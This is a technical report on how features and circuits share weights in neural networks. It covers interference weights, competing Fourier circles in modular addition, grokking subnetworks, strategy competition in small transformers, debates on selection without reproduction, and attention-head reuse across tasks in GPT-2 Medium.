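The two strategies compete for the same patterns. Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination use all 16, leaving no room for a fifth. If features never occur together, the same neurons can store 16. Most real cases are in between, because features are sparse and many combinations never occur, which leaves patterns free for other features.

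This affects whether a part has a boundary. In the compositional code, training can change how the network treats red things by changing the weights that read the "red" neuron, without changing the weights for shapes. The dense code has no separate weights for red that training could change in this way.

In toy models, Elhage and colleagues also found that features that often occur together tended to get nearly perpendicular directions, and that most overlap was between features that rarely occur together. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that place correlated features close together, so that the interference strengthens the correct reading.

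### Shared dimensions without shared weights

In the toy model, features in superposition don't share weights. Each feature has its own column of W, so a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions has 12,000 weights in W, 30 for each feature. Doubling column 7 doesn't change column 12. It also doesn't change the network's output for feature 12 when that feature is present alone, because that output depends only on column 12 and the feature's bias.

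*Spectral Superposition* (2026) states that modifying one feature inevitably perturbs others that share its directions. This is true of activations. If column 7 gets longer, the presence of feature 7 causes a larger false reading of feature 12, and training may then push the two columns apart. But the two features are still stored separately, and they interact as two plants competing for light do.

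Features can have separate weights even when they share the neurons that compute on them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU to each of 100 sparse input features. With the usual squared error as the loss, it learned 50 of the features perfectly and ignored the other 50. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Yet every feature had 50 input weights and 50 output weights that no other feature used, because each had its own position in the input and the output.

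By contrast, a layer deep inside a large network takes its inputs from the activations of the previous layer, where many features already overlap, and its outputs have to serve many features too. Each weight in the layer connects one neuron to another, so all the circuits that pass through both neurons share it.

### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, make this point about any two layers that both have features in superposition, because the weights between them are also in superposition. They took the original toy model and treated the product WᵀW as a table of connections from every feature to every feature. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with strength 1 and to the others with strength 0. But with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the table's 10,000 entries all come from only 2,000 trained numbers in W, and many entries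 that should be zero are not.

Olah and colleagues call the unwanted entries *interference weights*. They are real connections, in that one feature does affect the other, but they raise the loss or at least don't lower it. One way to find them is to remove a connection and see whether the loss rises. Another is to train two networks from different random starting points and compare them. The useful connections matched across the two networks, while the interference weights were unrelated.

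In this first model, most interference weights were small. A second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, had interference weights as large as some useful ones, so a researcher could not separate the two kinds by size alone. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the connections in a replication of the first model, and removing the harmful ones brought the loss below that of the original network.

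An interference weight persists because it is a by-product of weights that the network needs for something else. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless variant becomes common because it is next to a useful one on the chromosome.

Two circuits can also share all their weights. Olah and colleagues describe two features stored as +1 and −1 in one dimension, both of which the network must multiply by two. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Training that strengthens one doubling circuit strengthens the other equally, so there is only one candidate for a unit of selection, even though there are two features.

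### How many circuits fit into one set of weights

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a layer that detects every pair of features that are present together. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, the network averages the outputs of the neurons that receive both. The circuits for different pairs share many neurons and weights, since each neuron helps detect many pairs and the weights from A are used for every pair that includes A. Other features sometimes make the same neurons fire, but the average is still close to correct if few features are present at once.

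Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind, though it can represent exponentially many. The core of the proof is a counting argument. A network that could be set up to compute any ordered list of pairs must have different weights for each list. Distinguishing all the possible lists of m′ pairs takes at least about m′ log m′ bits, and the weights must store all of them. Since n neurons have about n² weights between layers, the number of computed features cannot grow much faster than n². Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies to an architecture that must handle every task in the family, so one particular task may need a smaller network.

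Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from pairs of features to whole circuits. They showed how to compress many small networks, each with its own task, into one large network, provided that only a few are active at a time. The number of small networks that fit grows with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons. The large network's list of weights is the sum of one list for each small network. On this picture, a circuit has a definite boundary even though no weight belongs to it alone, because anyone who knew its list could subtract it from the sum.

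That would be a strong reply to premise 3 of the standard objection, that circuits stored in shared weights cannot be passed on separately. However, real weights may not be sums. In the doubling example, a sum would give 2 + 2 = 4, but the shared weight is 2. Olah and colleagues suspect the combination is often closer to a maximum than to a sum, in which case subtracting one circuit would damage another. Bushnaq and Mendel also say real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction.

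In the older paper *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in one set of parameters and could retrieve each one individually. Each model could go through thousands of training steps without significantly disturbing the others. They designed the method to keep the models apart, so the experiment shows that shared weights allow separate learning but not that ordinary training produces it.

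### A worked example: five circuits in four weights

The following calculation is original to this report. It shows how much a training step on one circuit changes another when both use the same weight matrix, M.

Suppose circuit k responds to an input direction vₖ by producing an output direction uₖ, both of length one. Its contribution to M is the matrix uₖvₖᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in uₖ times the j-th number in vₖ. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) showed that gradient descent on pairs of inputs and outputs produces weight matrices that are weighted sums of such terms. The circuit's strength is how much of uₖ comes out when vₖ goes in:

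sₖ = uₖᵀMvₖ

The most direct way to strengthen circuit k is to add a small multiple ε of uₖvₖᵀ to M. This raises sₖ by ε. It also changes the strength of any other circuit l by

ε (uₗ·uₖ)(vₗ·vₖ)

so the overlap is (uₗ·uₖ)(vₗ·vₖ). If either the inputs or the outputs of the two circuits are perpendicular, the overlap is zero, although the circuits use the same weights. If the inputs are similar and the outputs are opposite, the overlap is negative.

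Take five circuits in two dimensions whose directions form a pentagon, with u = v for each. M has four weights. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their overlap is cos² 72° ≈ 0.095. The other pairs are 144° apart, so their overlap is cos² 144° ≈ 0.65. If a training step raises one circuit by 1, its two neighbours each rise by 0.095 and the other two each rise by 0.65. Circuits whose features point in nearly opposite directions overlap the most, although the ReLU makes this kind of interference harmless when the network only stores the features.

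Circuit 1 still gains on all four of its rivals, so a step can favour one circuit over another even when they overlap heavily. But the overlap limits which combinations of strengths are possible. Because u = v, the five strengths depend on only three numbers in M (the two diagonal entries and the sum of the other two), so only three of the strengths can be set independently. If training raises circuit 1's strength by 1 and holds its two neighbours fixed, the other two circuits must each rise by 0.62. If it holds those two fixed instead, the neighbours must each fall by 1.62.

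Circuits interfere much less in a wide layer. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of about 0.03 in size. If the circuits' input and output directions are both random, the typical overlap between two circuits is 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.001. Strengthening one circuit by 1 then changes another by about a thousandth, and M's million weights allow up to a million such strengths to be set independently. Any two circuits are almost completely separate, even though each uses essentially all million weights. Separateness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the angles between the circuits as well as on how many weights they share.

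### When small overlaps add up

An overlap of 0.001 between two circuits is negligible, but a circuit in a large network may overlap with many others. Suppose training strengthens 10,000 other circuits by 1 each. If the overlaps are as often negative as positive, their effects mostly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of circuits. The circuit then changes by about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. It would take a million other circuits, as many as there are weights, to change it by about 1. This agrees with *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), which proved that a matrix with random directions can store roughly as many associations as it has parameters. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) notes that one step of gradient descent is enough to produce such a memory.

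If the overlaps all have the same sign, they do not cancel, and 1,000 other circuits are enough to change the circuit by 1. But if every circuit receives about the same boost, their order hardly changes, and the overlap mainly distorts the network's output.

Similar circuits are a more serious problem. If two circuits' input directions have a dot product of 0.3, and so do their output directions, the overlap is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, about 90 times the typical value for random directions. Circuits for related facts are likely to be similar in this way. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) argues that networks need to place related meanings close together to generalise, and that interference then grows in proportion to the number of stored facts times their average similarity.

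Attempts to edit language models suggest that this happens in practice. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) examines methods that change single facts in a trained model by altering its weights. One edit usually works, but performance collapses after dozens or hundreds. The paper attributes this to overlap between the representations of different facts, which causes interference that accumulates with each edit. Perpendicular representations would not interfere.

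Noise can also add up while a network runs, even if its weights are fixed. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected the mathematics of Bushnaq and Mendel's construction, which had underestimated this effect. An active circuit leaks a little noise into inactive ones, whose weights still pass it on to the active circuits in the next layer. Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons contains 4,000 circuits, each ten neurons wide, and five are active. Leaving out constant factors, Linsefors and Bushnaq's formulas imply that the noise would double in every layer if nothing stopped it.

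In their corrected construction, the ReLU blocks most of the noise. Neurons that only inactive circuits use stay at zero, so noise can pass only through the neurons of active circuits. In the same example, the typical error is about 14% of the signal at the second layer and grows slowly after that. This requires each circuit to use only a small fraction of the neurons. Linsefors reports preliminary experiments in which small networks learned such sparse connections when their inputs were noisy, but not when the inputs were clean. Noise between circuits may therefore push training towards clearer boundaries between them.

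Ordinary training, unlike most editing, corrects the shared weights when an overlap causes errors. This works as long as M has enough freedom to satisfy both circuits and the training data keeps including examples that use each of them. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which interference between associations depended on both how often each one appeared and how similar they were. A circuit that is rarely used in training gets few corrections, so small changes from training other circuits have the most time to build up in it.

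## Modular addition: solutions that compete within the same weights

The overlaps calculated above are for a single training step. Over a whole training run, small differences between circuits can build up until some of them disappear. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed this process in a network small enough to measure every competing circuit throughout training.

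Their task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after nine is two, because the count starts again at twelve. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Earlier researchers had found that networks often solve this by representing the numbers as points around circles and adding them by rotation.

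### Many circles in one embedding

The network first looks up a list of d trainable numbers for each of its two inputs in a table called the *embedding*. In the standard set-up, d was 128, and the two lists then passed through two layers of 100 neurons each. Ding and colleagues also used strong *weight decay* (0.5), which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights that do not help reduce the loss fade towards zero.

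There are several ways to place the numbers on a circle. The circle with frequency k puts the number t at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)). If k is 1, the numbers follow each other in order, like the hours on a clock. If k is 2, each number is two places on from the last, and the sequence goes round twice. With p = 59 there are 29 different circles. Because 59 is prime, relabelling the numbers turns any of these circles into any other, so none is better suited to the task.

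Before training, the embedding is made of random numbers and contains a little of every circle. Ding and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to measure how much of each circle it contained. They called the squared size of each component its signal. The signals were roughly equal at first, but by the end of training three to five circles had large signals and the rest had decayed almost to nothing.

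Every number in the embedding contributes to every circle, so the representation is fully distributed, but the circles can still be separated exactly. An embedding for 59 inputs and 128 dimensions has 59 × 128 = 7,552 numbers. The Fourier transform rewrites these as 256 numbers for each of the 29 circles and 128 for the average, also 7,552 in total. Doubling one circle's 256 numbers changes nearly every entry in the embedding but leaves the other 28 circles unchanged. The circles share weights in the later layers, where their signals all pass through the same neurons.

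### Which circles survive

Circles that started larger were more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained a network from each 50 times, varying the training data and the starting weights in the other layers. A circle's survival rate correlated with its initial signal at 0.85. They then changed the initial signal of a single circle by hand. The circle almost always survived when they made its signal much larger than the others, and rarely when they made it much smaller. A circle's early size is therefore a cause of its later size, as heredity in the broad sense requires.

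This heredity is incomplete. In another test, Ding and colleagues built embeddings in which two circles had substantial signals and all the others were close to zero. The circle with the larger signal always survived, and the other survived more often when its signal was larger. But sometimes a circle that started near zero grew and became part of the final solution, and they had no explanation for this.

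The change in a circle's signal over the first few training steps also predicted whether the circle would survive. Weight decay shrank all the signals at first, and those that shrank least were more likely to last. A simple classifier that used both the initial signal and its early change separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will die is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is informative only if it was tested on a more even mix of survivors and non-survivors. The correlation and the changes made by hand are better evidence.

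Ding and colleagues describe a circle's initial signal and early growth as measures of its "fitness". The word is slightly misleading, because the circles are equivalent and a circle survives through a lucky start rather than by being better at addition.

The circles compete for room in the weights. When Ding and colleagues increased the embedding dimension from 16 to 128, more circles survived. Without weight decay, all the circles survived, but the network failed on sums outside its training data. As they raised the weight decay from zero, the number of surviving circles gradually fell.

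The surviving circles also work only in combination. When Ding and colleagues kept one circle and removed the others, the network could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. A short calculation suggests that combining circles helps because wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on another. Suppose a circle of frequency k gives each possible answer a score of cos(2πke/59), where e is the distance from the correct answer. The correct answer scores 1, and on a single circle the best wrong answer scores 0.994. If the network averages the scores from the circles of frequency 1, 4 and 16, the best wrong answer scores only 0.63.

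Ding and colleagues also looked for equations that would describe how the signals influenced each other. They first tried the kind that ecologists use for predators and prey, in which the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. These equations had too many adjustable terms, and their predictions soon became unstable. A simpler set worked well:

dxᵢ/dt = Σ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, summed over all circles j

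Here xᵢ is the signal of circle i, αᵢⱼ is the effect of circle j on circle i, and bᵢ is a constant. Some pairs of circles helped each other and others hindered each other. Most of the α's could be set to zero without much loss of accuracy. Unlike the replicator equation, this equation allows a circle to grow from nothing, which is consistent with the revivals. But it is only a description fitted afterwards, and Ding and colleagues note that linear equations are not surprising for a wide network.

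### How a pattern spread over every weight can grow as a unit

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how a pattern without any weights of its own can grow as a whole in linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU or similar function between them.

They divided what such a network has to learn into *modes*. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and has a target strength s that depends on the training data. Suppose the network passes a mode through its first layer with strength a and through its second with strength b, so that its overall strength is ab. If time is scaled to remove the learning rate, gradient descent gives

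da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The two strengths reinforce each other, as any two weights in a row do. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the overall strength u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor (s − u) is the remaining error, and the factor u makes growth depend on the mode's current size. A small mode grows almost exponentially and then levels off as it approaches its target, much as a population does when it fills a habitat. Suppose two modes start at 0.001, one with a target of 2 and the other with a target of 1. When the stronger mode is halfway to its target, the weaker one has reached only 4% of its own.

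A mode grows as a unit because each training step adds more of the same pattern to the weights. Each weight changes in proportion to its part in the pattern, even though it also belongs to other modes. If the modes use perpendicular patterns in the hidden layer, they do not affect each other. Otherwise, the full equations contain extra terms that push the patterns apart until they are perpendicular. Simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula. A nonlinear network trained on the same task did too, although Saxe and colleagues caution that its match to the formula probably depends on the problem.

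So a mode has heredity and can grow separately, but it doesn't necessarily compete with other modes, because it stops growing when it reaches its own target, whatever the others do. Modes compete when the network has too few hidden neurons to hold them all. If it has ten and the data contain 20 modes, the only stable solution keeps the ten strongest. These are the modes that reduce the error most, whereas Ding's circles were equally useful and a head start determined which survived.

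Ordinary nonlinear networks also show some evidence of coordinated growth. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, recorded the weights of several networks during training and extracted directions along which many weights moved in fixed proportion. In small networks that learned a sine curve, ten of these directions reproduced nearly all of the change in the output. In a small language-like task, suppressing movement along the leading directions during training reduced accuracy on new examples, while suppressing comparable amounts of other movement did not. But Honarvar could compute the directions only after training. They describe how the weights moved and may not correspond to parts that last.

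### Races inside single neurons

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contest inside individual neurons. They trained a network with 512 neurons on modular addition with p = 23, which has 11 frequencies. Each neuron's weights began as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended up with just one.

Within a neuron, each frequency has a strength α in the input weights and a strength β in the output weights. It also has a phase in each layer, which is the position of the wave's peak. If the phases match in the right way, then early in training

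dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ

dβ/dt ≈ pα²

If the phases do not match, growth is slower at first, and the phases gradually align. He and colleagues proved that the frequency that starts with the best combination of size and alignment wins. The proof covers small starting weights and neurons that square their input, but their experiments with ReLU neurons showed the same pattern.

These equations give large frequencies an even greater advantage than Saxe's do. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are both aligned, with α = √2β, and one starts 10% larger than the other. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, it is twice the size of the other. If the equations still hold when it has grown a hundredfold, it is eleven times the size. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed 10% larger.

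A frequency that starts small grows slowly because it is small, so a slightly better one that appears late might never catch up. A useful gene, by contrast, keeps its full advantage while it is rare.

The early equations contain no terms that connect one frequency with another, so at this stage no frequency slows the others down. Competition in the stricter sense comes later. In a version of the experiment with weight decay, the leading frequency continued to grow while weight decay removed what was left of the others.

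All 11 frequencies survived among the 512 neurons, because different frequencies won in different neurons. Ding and colleagues therefore found three to five surviving frequencies because of their set-up, not because of a general limit. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also predicts that neurons will form groups that each specialise in one frequency, and that the network will learn the frequencies in steps.

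The competition also reduces the overlap between frequencies. At the start of training, every neuron carries all the frequencies, which are separate only as directions. By the end, each neuron carries just one, so a researcher could remove a frequency by removing its neurons.

### A small subnetwork that displaces a large one

The solution that leads early in training does not always win. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied a network in which an initially inactive solution displaced the one that had dominated.

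Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of three of them. The network had 1,000 neurons and had to learn which three numbers mattered from 1,000 training examples. It first learned to answer the training examples correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rose to 100%. This delayed jump is called *grokking*.

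Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that reproduced all of the network's predictions. This group was large before the jump, but afterwards it contained six or eight neurons in each of five runs. That matches the number of neurons in two designs they worked out for multiplying three such numbers, so the network may have found something similar.

Until shortly before the jump, the weights of these few neurons were about as large on average as those of the rest. Then their weights grew rapidly, while those of most other neurons decayed. The neurons that had been most active earlier grew slightly and then died out. The two subnetworks were largely separate, so in this case the boundary ran between whole neurons.

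Weight decay again supplied the pressure. Once the network got almost all the training examples right, it could lower the total penalty further only by using less weight, and a solution with six neurons incurs a smaller penalty than one with hundreds. The smaller solution also worked better on new examples, so the competition between parts improved the network as a whole. In Christiano's scenario, by contrast, a pattern gains influence at the expense of the whole.

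### Rivals that share parts

The circles and the parity subnetworks compete as fairly complete solutions. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a small network similar to a language model and found two strategies that competed in one layer while sharing the next.

They used a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, with two layers of eight *attention heads* each and no other processing layers. Attention heads move information from one position in a sequence to another. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image for the network to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third, and each character kept the same label throughout training.

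The network could therefore find the answer in two ways. In *in-context learning*, it finds the matching image in the sequence and copies the label beside it. In the rival strategy, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, it retrieves the third image's label from its weights and finds that label in the sequence. To tell the two apart, they swapped the labels in test sequences. A network using in-context learning then gave the swapped label, and one using the rival strategy gave the original.

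In-context learning appeared first and later faded as the memory-based strategy took over. Both were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. During the shift, the heads in the second layer kept doing nearly the same job, finding the right label and copying it to the output, while the heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layers with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the networks' behaviour, except in those from very early in training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the shift between strategies stopped.

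Because they shared a layer, the competing strategies also helped each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly if Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up with the memory-based strategy. That network had used in-context learning earlier, which might have shaped the layer, so they repeated the test with networks trained only on data for the memory-based strategy. Second layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer appeared, even on data that allowed both strategies.

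Singh and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a small mathematical model. Strategy 1 needs three lists of numbers, a, b and c, and strategy 2 needs d, b and c. The loss is

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + λ‖a‖²‖d‖²

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two strategies. Because the errors are multiplied, a low error in either strategy brings the loss down. The constant μ means that strategy 1 can never bring it all the way to zero. The last term, whose strength is λ, penalises having both a and d, as if they were competing for the first layer. In the simulation, d was eight times as long as a and took longer to learn. The network learned a first, and then a shrank back to zero as d caught up, while b and c remained in use.

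Based on the model, Singh and colleagues also tried to make in-context learning last by removing its long-run disadvantage. In the original data, the matching image and the third image showed the same character in different handwriting. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one.

This makes it harder to count winners and losers. When in-context learning disappeared, half of its circuit, the shared second layer, survived as part of the rival strategy's circuit. Each strategy was a combination of parts that training could assemble and take apart. Dawkins similarly described organisms as temporary combinations of longer-lasting genes, though this network never has more than one copy of the shared layer.

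### Selection without copies

No circle, frequency or strategy in these networks produces another one. Whether their competition is natural selection depends on whether selection requires reproduction, and philosophers of biology disagree about that.

People who argue against the requirement often cite the quaking aspen, whose trunks can grow from a shared root system and form a single grove that lives for thousands of years and crowds out other trees. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argued that selection acts on such a system through differences in how long its parts persist, even if the system never produces separate offspring. A circle growing within an embedding somewhat resembles such a grove spreading through a forest.

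Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, accepts part of this argument but points out that a population whose members only persist or die will usually die out before new adaptations can build up. Selection can still explain which members remain. Papale distinguishes two kinds of selection. The minimal kind requires *memory* (a correlation between successive states of the population) and variation that affects fitness. The full kind, which can produce new adaptations, also requires *regeneration*, meaning that the population replaces its losses by some process of multiplication, which need not involve parents.

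By these definitions, the circles undergo minimal selection. They differ in size, the differences affect how large they become, and each state of the embedding closely resembles the previous one. But the number of circles falls from 29 to about four, and apart from an occasional revival, nothing replaces those that disappear.

Zhang and Li (2025) would probably not object to this point. In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, they accept that unequal persistence can produce a weak form of selection, but they argue that selection needs reproduction with parents and offspring to build complex adaptations such as eyes.

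One of the thought experiments Zhang and Li criticize comes from the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau. A researcher makes artificial bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison and counts the survivors of each type. The researcher then makes a new batch in the same proportions as the survivors and repeats this until the most resistant type dominates. Charbonneau considers this selection without parents. Zhang and Li reply that the new bacteria did not descend from the old ones, and that the researcher did all the work of producing them. They compare the population to a swimmer whose every movement is made by people underwater.

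Only half of this reply applies to training. A program outside the network does compute every change, as the researcher does for the bacteria. But the program makes a small change to the existing weights rather than building each new circle from a written record, so the causal link between earlier and later circles is unbroken. Zhang and Li also limit their conclusion to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution requires reproduction, so their argument does not resolve the question for networks.

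Their next criticism applies more directly. Papale says memory is stronger the more similar successive states are. Suppose half of a population is black and half is white, and each black individual has three offspring while each white one has one. The next generation is 75% black. Selection has clearly occurred, but the population's memory counts as weak because its makeup changed so much. The same problem would arise in He's neurons, where one frequency's 10% lead can grow into an elevenfold difference. The mixture of frequencies changes greatly, but the leading frequency stays ahead. That is enough for heredity in the broad sense, which concerns each part rather than the whole mixture.

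### Are gradient steps random variation?

Arthur, who drops the requirement of reproduction, also does without populations. In this account, an entity with changeable features undergoes *cumulative selection* if it meets three conditions:

1. Its features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states persist longer than others.
3. The variation is slow enough that the entity does not keep losing what it has gained.

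The model is a single combination lock that never reproduces. It has 23 wheels of letters, and each correct letter stays in place once found. At one attempt per second, guessing the whole phrase at once would take about 10²⁵ years, while keeping the correct letters takes about ten minutes.

Arthur applies the recipe to neural networks, treating the whole network as the entity and its weights as the features. Gradient steps supply the variation. High-loss states have steep slopes and change quickly, so low-loss states last longer, and a small learning rate keeps the variation slow. The second and third conditions fit well, but the first is doubtful.

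In biology, mutations are random in the sense that being useful doesn't make them more likely to occur. Selection then supplies the direction. A gradient step already has a direction because the training program calculates which way reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent adds some randomness because it estimates the slope from samples of the data. Suppose the true slope of the loss with respect to a weight is 2 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. About 98% of steps then go in the right direction, compared with half of random mutations. If the standard deviation is 20, only 54% do, and the steps look much more like random variation with a slight bias.

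This kind of randomness isn't necessary, however. In experiments by He and colleagues, the loss was calculated over the complete set of sums, so there was no sampling noise after the random starting weights, yet one frequency still came to dominate each neuron. Ordinary gradient descent also keeps every step, good or bad, rather than trying variants and discarding the failures. The correspondence that Whitelam and colleagues proved suggests a better comparison, in which each gradient step combines variation and selection.

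Arthur doesn't call ordinary learning cumulative selection, because nobody learns French by speaking gibberish until someone replies. Gradient descent seems more like learning French than like the lock example.

Even if the recipe applies, the whole network is what adapts. The recipe does not identify circles or circuits as units that compete inside the network, but it does not rule them out either. Arthur similarly describes a population's sex ratio both as a feature of the group and as the result of competition among individuals, and regards both descriptions as valid.

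Another of Arthur's distinctions suits the circles better. A *progressive sieve* is a series of meshes that lets through smaller and smaller beads. The beads that reach the bottom were there from the start, though selection may appear to have produced them gradually. Arthur does not count this as cumulative selection, because nothing generates new variation. The list of 29 frequencies is also fixed from the start, and competition mostly removes entries from it. The surviving circles do become cleaner, but that improvement comes from the gradient, which changes each circle only in ways that reduce the loss or the penalty on its weights.

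## Reused attention heads in language models: modular circuits without copies

The networks that learned modular addition had only one task, so their parts could only compete to do the same job. A language model learns many tasks at once, and a part that helps with one may also help with others. The best-documented examples are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

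### How an induction head works

An *induction head* continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces somebody called Zorin Pell, and "Zorin" comes up again a page later. The next word is probably "Pell", and a language model can predict this even if the name never appeared in its training data. It uses two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "Pell", a head in an early layer attends to the previous word and records, at the position of "Pell", that the word before it was "Zorin".
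2. At the second "Zorin", the induction head attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current word, which is the position of "Pell".
3. The induction head copies "Pell" to the current position, which makes "Pell" more likely as the next word.

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a *query* at the current position and another called a *key* at each position so far. It attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query, and it copies a third list, the *value*, from them. The head adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total of activations at each position that all later layers can read.

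The procedure doesn't depend on any particular word, so an induction head can be useful in almost any text. The small transformer that Singh and colleagues trained used much the same two steps for in-context learning.

Attention heads have clear boundaries because the designers of a transformer give each head its own weights. GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 384 heads, each with about 262,000 weights that no other head uses. Training can therefore change one head's weights without changing those of the others. But a head does not always correspond to a single function, since it may do several jobs or share a job with other heads.

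### Completing a sentence with the right name

Consider the sentence "Anna and Ben went to the lake, and Ben gave a towel to". The next word should be "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 which heads perform it in GPT-2 Small, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium:

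1. Several heads, including induction heads, detect that "Ben" occurs twice.
2. *Inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence, as a signal that reduces later heads' attention to "Ben".
3. *Mover heads* attend to the names and copy the one they attend to most. Because of the inhibition signal, this is "Anna".

Another head, a *negative mover head*, attends to the second "Ben" and directly lowers the probability of that name. In all 1,000 test sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one.

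Merullo and colleagues identified these heads by *path patching*. They ran the model on two sentences that differed only in who gave the present. They repeated one run with a single head's output replaced by its output from the other sentence. They let this change affect only the part of the model they wanted to test. If the model's preference for the correct name dropped, the head mattered. They began with the heads that affect the prediction directly and worked backwards.

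### The same heads in a second task

The second task looks very different from the first. A prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a red cup, a green ball and a black pen, and asks for the colour of one of them. To answer, the model has to find the right object earlier in the text and copy its colour.

GPT-2 Medium again uses heads that detect repetition, because the question repeats the name of an object in the list. It then relies on three *content gatherer heads* instead of inhibition heads. The content gatherers carry information about the question to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

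The two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of those (78%) belonged to both. Four heads were only in the name circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three were only in the colour circuit (the content gatherers). Two random sets of the same sizes, 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the model's 384 would share about two. The percentage depends on how important a head must be to count as part of a circuit, and the study counted the top 2% at each stage.

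On the colour task, the model always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all three colours instead of concentrating it on the two wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes.

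Part of this gain is unsurprising. The researchers had to know the answer in order to choose the wrong colours, and the negative mover lowers the probability of anything it attends to. Adjusting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are better evidence, because they work mainly through other heads. Adjusting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The combination of inhibition and mover heads therefore works as a unit in a task where the model had not been using it properly.

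### How far the reuse extends

These are early results from a small model, and the same study found much less overlap on other tasks. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a plausible end year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, three also belonged to the name circuit and four to the colour circuit. In another, the model had to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in that circuit, all mover heads, belonged to both the name and colour circuits. The year and capital tasks both depended heavily on the layers between the attention layers, which the name and colour circuits hardly used.

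The two tasks also shared fewer heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none did in GPT-2 XL. Yet of the ten heads most important for the names task in GPT-2 XL, four also worked as mover heads in the colour task, and a fifth as a negative mover. A large model seems to have several heads that can copy, and different tasks rely on different ones.

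Later evidence is also mixed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Nainani and colleagues varied the prompts in the name task and found that the model reused the circuit with some extra input connections. In the 2026 paper's experiments, heads selected on a symbolic version of a task also affected the answers to a version in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes or a no, so the heads may have been reused only for the final step of producing the answer. The paper warns against assuming either reuse or no reuse in a new setting.

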